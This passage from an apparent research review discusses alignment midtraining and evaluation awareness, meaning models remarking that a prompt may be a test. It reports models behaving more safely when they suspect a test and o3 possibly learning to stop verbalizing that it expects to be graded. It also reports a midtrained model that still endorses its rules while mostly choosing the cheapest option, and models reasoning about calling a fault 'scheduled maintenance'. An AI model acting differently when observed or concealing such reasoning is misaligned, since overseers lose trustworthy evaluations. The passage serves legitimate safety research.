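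Evidence from larger models mostly concerns midtraining, and it is mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI followed up the work of Tice and colleagues with *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. According to the summary in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI found that the effects tend to disappear during reasoning training and bring no clear improvement on more realistic tests. A commentary on OpenAI's results adds that documents about misaligned AI usually helped as much as documents about aligned AI, which resembles the reversal in Tice and colleagues' results. Perhaps documents about misaligned AI mainly teach the model what misalignment is, and later training can then discourage it.

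Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had more success at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training Claude on synthetic documents about its constitution improved its behaviour on autonomous-task tests it had not been trained on, and the improvement could persist through later reinforcement learning. Developers don't always publish their data and training recipes, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

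Baines and colleagues tested models of up to 110 billion parameters in an invented world where an AI assigns trading ships to routes. They midtrained the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest choice also followed the charter. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the cheapest choice cut that rate to 13 percent.

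The midtraining also generalized only weakly to rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated, raising compliance from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B. The setting is artificial and most results come from one run, but the fall from 90 to 13 percent is too large to dismiss easily. At least in this setting, using a larger model did not make the midtrained motive secure.

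In conversation, the model whose behaviour had changed still stated the charter's rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as the model trained without the conflicting examples. A questionnaire at the two checkpoints would have shown almost no change in values, although the model now usually chose the cheapest ship.

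## Does awareness of being tested distort comparisons between checkpoints?

It can, because some models refuse harmful requests more often when they mention in their reasoning that the request may be a test. In the open models where researchers have measured this, the effect on average refusal rates seems small, perhaps a percentage point. It could be larger in models that mention tests more often, and researchers have no reliable way to measure awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

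Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning includes a remark such as "this could be a test", the remark counts as verbalized evaluation awareness. The term covers only what the model writes, not whether it is conscious.

Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests when its reasoning mentions a test and 70 percent when it doesn't, and further training changes neither rate. At an early checkpoint, its reasoning mentions a test for 5 percent of harmful requests, so it refuses 71 percent overall. At a later checkpoint, its reasoning mentions a test for 25 percent, so it refuses 75 percent. The model looks more cautious, although it is no more likely to refuse a harmful request that doesn't look like a test.

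If v is the share of answers that mention a test, the measured refusal rate is

R = v · R_test + (1 − v) · R_other,

where R_test and R_other are the refusal rates with and without such a remark. If the remark itself causes the difference, it adds v · (R_test − R_other) to the total. In the example, that is 1 point at the early checkpoint and 5 points at the later one.

### How often Olmo 3 mentions a test

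Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, tracked these remarks through the training of the 32B Think model. They used 444 harmful prompts: 100 each from AdvBench, JailbreakBench, HarmfulQA and Fortress, and 44 from AgentHarm, which asks an AI agent to carry out harmful tasks. Each checkpoint answered every prompt eight times. A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, quoted any passages in the reasoning that considered the possibility of an evaluation. An answer counted if the judge found any.

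Remarks about tests were rare during pretraining. At the last of five pretraining checkpoints, the model completed its reasoning section in 68 percent of answers, and about 1.2 percent of the completed sections mentioned a test. Base models have no reasoning format, so Bharadwaj and Kirk borrowed one from the Think model. They warn that the result depends on this choice.

The released base model seems to have a much higher rate, about 15 percent averaged over the five sets of prompts. Midtraining and long-context extension come between the last pretraining checkpoint and this model. A reader who tested the checkpoints from those stages traced most of the jump to long-context extension. The check was informal, but its result is plausible because the data for both stages includes reasoning written by other models. Post-training may therefore not be the only source of the habit.

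The rate rose again early in SFT. It was already high at the first SFT checkpoint measured, around step 1,000, and then declined slightly. To find out more precisely when it rose, researchers reran the start of SFT on Ai2's data in its original order. The release, cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, provides checkpoints at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 but does not report the rate at any of them.

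After DPO, the rate was far lower on all five sets of prompts. It then rose during RLVR, when Bharadwaj and Kirk measured it at ten checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B Think between steps 50 and 2,300. The increase was by a factor of about 1.5 on average and 2 to 2.5 on Fortress, whose prompts are more detailed and realistic, though Fortress still had the lowest rate of the five. The rates fluctuated between checkpoints. With an effective sample of about 200 answers per point, a rate of 10 percent has a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points, so the overall trend is better evidence than any single rise or fall.

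An earlier study by Goodfire and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared Olmo 3 32B Think with Olmo 3.1 32B Think. According to Ai2's descriptions, the two models share the same base model and the same SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning data, but 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR. The rate was roughly twice as high in 3.1. Few comparisons between released models isolate one stage so well, though this is still a single training run.

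### Why did the rate fall during DPO?

The model may pick up remarks about tests from the SFT data. Bharadwaj and Kirk ran the same judge on the answers to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data. It found remarks about tests in 21 percent of the SFT answers, which came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 8 percent of the preferred DPO answers and 1.6 percent of the rejected ones. These datasets come from the 7B model's training recipe, so they may not match the 32B model's data exactly.

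The DPO figures are puzzling because the rate of mentioning tests fell even though preferred answers mention them more often than rejected ones do. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that it fell because 8 percent is still lower than 21 percent. Their explanation would make sense if DPO imitated the preferred answers, but DPO rewards what distinguishes them from the rejected ones.

Readers of the study showed the problem with a simplified model in which an answer either mentions a test or doesn't, and nothing else matters. Let a be the share of preferred answers that mention a test and b the share of rejected answers that do. Let d be the change in the log-odds of a mention during DPO. If the two answers in a pair are independent, the DPO loss is lowest when

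β · d = log( a / (1 − a) ) − log( b / (1 − b) ).

The right-hand side is positive whenever a is larger than b. With a = 0.08 and b = 0.016, it is 1.68, so DPO should make such remarks more common, whatever the rate was after SFT.

Real answers also differ in length, style and quality, so the fall may be a side effect of some other difference that DPO reinforced. Ai2 released only one checkpoint from this stage, so it's unclear whether the rate fell gradually or suddenly. Bharadwaj and Kirk are trying to rerun DPO, saving intermediate checkpoints.

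### How much does it inflate refusal?

According to Bharadwaj and Kirk's summary of the study by Goodfire and UK AISI, about 3 to 6 percent of answers mentioned an evaluation, and refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 points more common among those answers than among the rest. By the formula above, even the highest figures add only 0.06 × 18, or about 1.1 points, to the average refusal rate. Doubling the share of answers that mention an evaluation from 3 to 6 percent would add about half a point.

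The effect is also too small to explain the largest changes in refusal between checkpoints. If refusal were 18 points higher in answers that mention a test, and DPO reduced the share of such answers from 20 percent to zero, measured refusal would fall by 3.6 points. In the OLMo 2 1B experiments by Lu and colleagues, DPO lowered refusal by 12 to 52 points, depending on the test. But an effect of a few points could matter for smaller differences, such as those between two nearby RLVR checkpoints.

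Even these estimates depend on the assumption that the remark causes the refusal. Some prompts are so blatant that they lead to both a refusal and a remark about testing. Suppose a model answers two prompts eight times each. It refuses the first every time and mentions a test in six of those answers. It never refuses the second and mentions a test once. Overall, it refuses in 86 percent of the answers that mention a test and 22 percent of the others, even though the remark makes no difference to the refusal rate on either prompt.

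Bharadwaj and Kirk avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same Fortress prompt. Answers that mentioned a test were still somewhat more likely to be refusals. This gap seemed to widen during RLVR, though it varied a lot between checkpoints, and it showed no clear trend during SFT. The comparison doesn't prove that awareness of being tested causes refusal, because an answer that starts out cautiously may be more likely both to mention a test and to end in a refusal.

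Editing the reasoning is a more direct test, but the results conflict. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), the Goodfire and UK AISI study found that remarks about being tested caused Kimi K2.5 to refuse more often on Fortress. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted such remarks into the reasoning of eight open-weight models, or removed them, and had the models continue from there. They found little effect on the answers across four benchmarks. The effect probably depends on the model and the prompts.

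The kind of test the model suspects also matters. Some of the quoted remarks in the Olmo data suggest that the user may be testing the AI's boundaries. A model that refuses for this reason might also refuse a real user who tried the same thing, so the refusal wouldn't necessarily inflate its measured safety. A remark that researchers are grading the answer is more worrying, because the model might behave differently when it doesn't expect to be graded.

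### Inside the model

Heidari and colleagues examined whether models' activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, even when the models don't mention being tested. They studied the base, SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints of Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B. For each checkpoint, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in that one described a real user and the other an evaluation. They then measured how well this direction separated WildChat's real conversations from questions in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure.

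The direction already separated the two sets in the base models, and the separation improved after SFT and changed little afterwards. At the best layer of each finished model, the AUROC was above 0.7, while random directions scored about 0.5. The SFT, DPO and Think directions were almost identical (cosine similarity of at least 0.998), but their similarity to the base direction was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. Harm directions in Olmo 3 7B also changed most at SFT, so the shift may be part of a general reorganisation rather than specific to tests.

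There is moderate evidence that the models have an internal concept of evaluation. The direction was built from matched pairs, which makes it less likely that style or topic explains the result. But MASK questions and WildChat conversations still differ in style and topic. At several layers of the Olmo models, the AUROC also fell below 0.5, meaning the direction ranked the two sets in the wrong order.

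The direction also did not predict which answers would mention a test. Across all six models in the study, its correlation with the judge's scores never exceeded 0.19 and was usually no better than a random direction's. Steering the models by pushing their activations towards the evaluation side still raised the average score, by up to about 0.7 in the 7B Think model and 0.2 in the 32B one, on a scale from 0 to 3.

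Heidari and colleagues say in their summary that steering had a stronger effect at each successive stage. Their detailed results support this for the 7B model, but among the 32B checkpoints, steering affected the base model most. The internal signal, the written remarks and the response to steering therefore changed differently during training, so researchers can't substitute one for another.

### Two rubrics, two histories

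A judge can also introduce differences between checkpoints. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the same answers, three for each of 1,000 MASK prompts, with two rubrics. The strict rubric used a scale from 0 to 3, counted only remarks about being evaluated or observed, and required the lower score when the judge was unsure. The loose rubric used a scale from 0 to 100 and defined only the two ends. The table shows how many answers scored above zero under each rubric, and how often the rubrics agreed on whether an answer did.

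| Checkpoint | Strict rubric | Loose rubric | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.5% | 9.2% | 91% |
| 7B SFT | 3.7% | 66.8% | 37% |
| 7B DPO | 2.5% | 58.4% | 44% |
| 7B Think | 3.2% | 57.6% | 45% |
| 32B base | 0.9% | 14.9% | 86% |
| 32B SFT | 3.4% | 63.9% | 39% |
| 32B DPO | 3.8% | 56.7% | 47% |
| 32B Think | 6.1% | 59.8% | 45% |

By the strict rubric, SFT made a rare remark slightly less rare. By the loose one, it made most answers evaluation-aware. The high agreement on the base models is also misleading. If two judges gave 0.5 and 9.2 percent of answers a positive score at random, they would agree 90 percent of the time, simply because both would score most answers zero. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is

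κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The rubrics' agreement on individual answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was about 0.09 for both base models and 0.03 to 0.06 for the post-trained ones. Agreement was low at every stage, but this became obvious only after SFT.

The loose rubric seems to have mostly measured a change in writing style. The finished models often reason about their instructions, such as how to describe a technical fault as "scheduled maintenance" when their assigned role requires it, and the loose rubric gave such passages very high scores. Heidari and colleagues read 80 answers from finished Qwen and Olmo models that scored zero on the strict rubric and at least 75 on the loose one. Only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation. The strict rubric is therefore more believable, although nobody compared either one with human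 ratings.

Even the strict rates depend on how the models generate their answers. When the models answered each prompt once, always choosing the most likely next token and with double the length limit, the rate was 6.5 percent for 7B Think and 5.4 percent for 32B Think. In these answers, the rate rises more between DPO and Think for the 7B model than for the 32B model, the opposite of the pattern in the table.

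The strict rubric also shows no sharp fall at DPO like the one in Bharadwaj and Kirk's study. That fall may be specific to the kind of prompt rather than a general effect of DPO, since their prompts were harmful requests and MASK tests honesty.

### Larger changes in closed models

The rate can rise much further in closed models. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI confirms a result it first published in September 2025 with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. During part of the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 model, the share of answers to alignment tests that mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. On capability tests, the rate stayed at zero. This training aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training, so examples from safety training can't explain the rise.

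The rise in awareness did not consistently make the model look safer. In one test, the model fills in a private survey about its attitude to power and must then give a safety board a copy. It reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. An increase in awareness therefore does not by itself show that a safety score is inflated.

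Awareness of being tested appears to have affected other results. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from late 2025, Hobbhahn describes experiments in which Apollo and OpenAI edited a model's reasoning. Removing remarks about evaluation increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting them decreased it. Both effects were partial, perhaps because deleting the visible remarks left other traces of the same idea.

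Anthropic looked for the cause inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Hobbhahn's account of the system card (the company's report on the model), Anthropic found features that became much stronger during alignment training, many of them related to fake or suspicious content. When Anthropic suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on them, though Hobbhahn notes that the cause is still uncertain. A feature for fictional content could affect behaviour without making the model more aware that it is being tested.

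Hobbhahn also reports that, according to the system card for the later Claude Opus 4.5, verbalized awareness rose during training to about the level of Sonnet 4.5, despite a different procedure. He believes that Sonnet 4.5's awareness came mostly from alignment training, whereas o3's came from capabilities training. The stage responsible therefore seems to differ between models.

### What researchers can correct for

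The simplest precaution is to report how often the model remarks that it is being tested, alongside its refusal rate, at every checkpoint, using the same prompts, settings and judge. Researchers can then compare refusal only among answers without such a remark. But this excludes different answers at each checkpoint, so the remaining prompts may be easier or harder to refuse. Comparing answers to the same prompt with and without the remark helps, although it excludes prompts that the model always or never identifies as a test. Researchers also need to check the judge against human readers at each checkpoint, because its errors can change with the model's style.

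The words a model uses to refer to being tested may also change during training. OpenAI found that during o3's training, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly came to mean oversight or grading outside the scenario. A judge that looked only for obvious words would miss more remarks about testing at later checkpoints.

More realistic prompts reduce test awareness itself. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment, and Fortress's detailed prompts drew the fewest remarks about being tested from Olmo 3. But it is hard to predict which scenarios a model will treat as real. Hobbhahn describes a scenario about a successor to o4-mini that the model rejected as implausible because it predicted that the next model would be GPT-5. Checkpoints could therefore differ in whether they treat the same scenario as real.

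Removing remarks about tests from the training data may not be enough. For one short training run, Apollo and OpenAI selected only examples without such remarks, and the rate of such remarks still went up. Training directly against them could make the problem worse by teaching the model to leave them out. On a test of whether o3 falsifies logs, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of answers between the late reinforcement learning checkpoint and the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or stopped writing down that it expected to be graded.

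Steering against evaluation awareness doesn't depend on the model writing that it is being tested. But a steering direction from one checkpoint may not work at another, and the same strength can have different effects. Steering can also change the model in unrelated ways. Another tool, which translates activations into written explanations, detects evaluation awareness less often when researchers make the prompts more realistic, but researchers have no independent record of what the model represents to check those explanations against.

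Some training may also raise safety scores without making models say they are being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite work by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned models on documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer without mentioning a test. If one training stage contains more such documents than another, comparing their checkpoints could be misleading even when neither checkpoint ever mentions a test.

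Looking inside a model requires access to its weights or activations, which developers of closed models rarely share. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access to deal with test awareness that models don't verbalize, and cites the steering experiments on Anthropic's Mythos Preview as an example of what such access allows.
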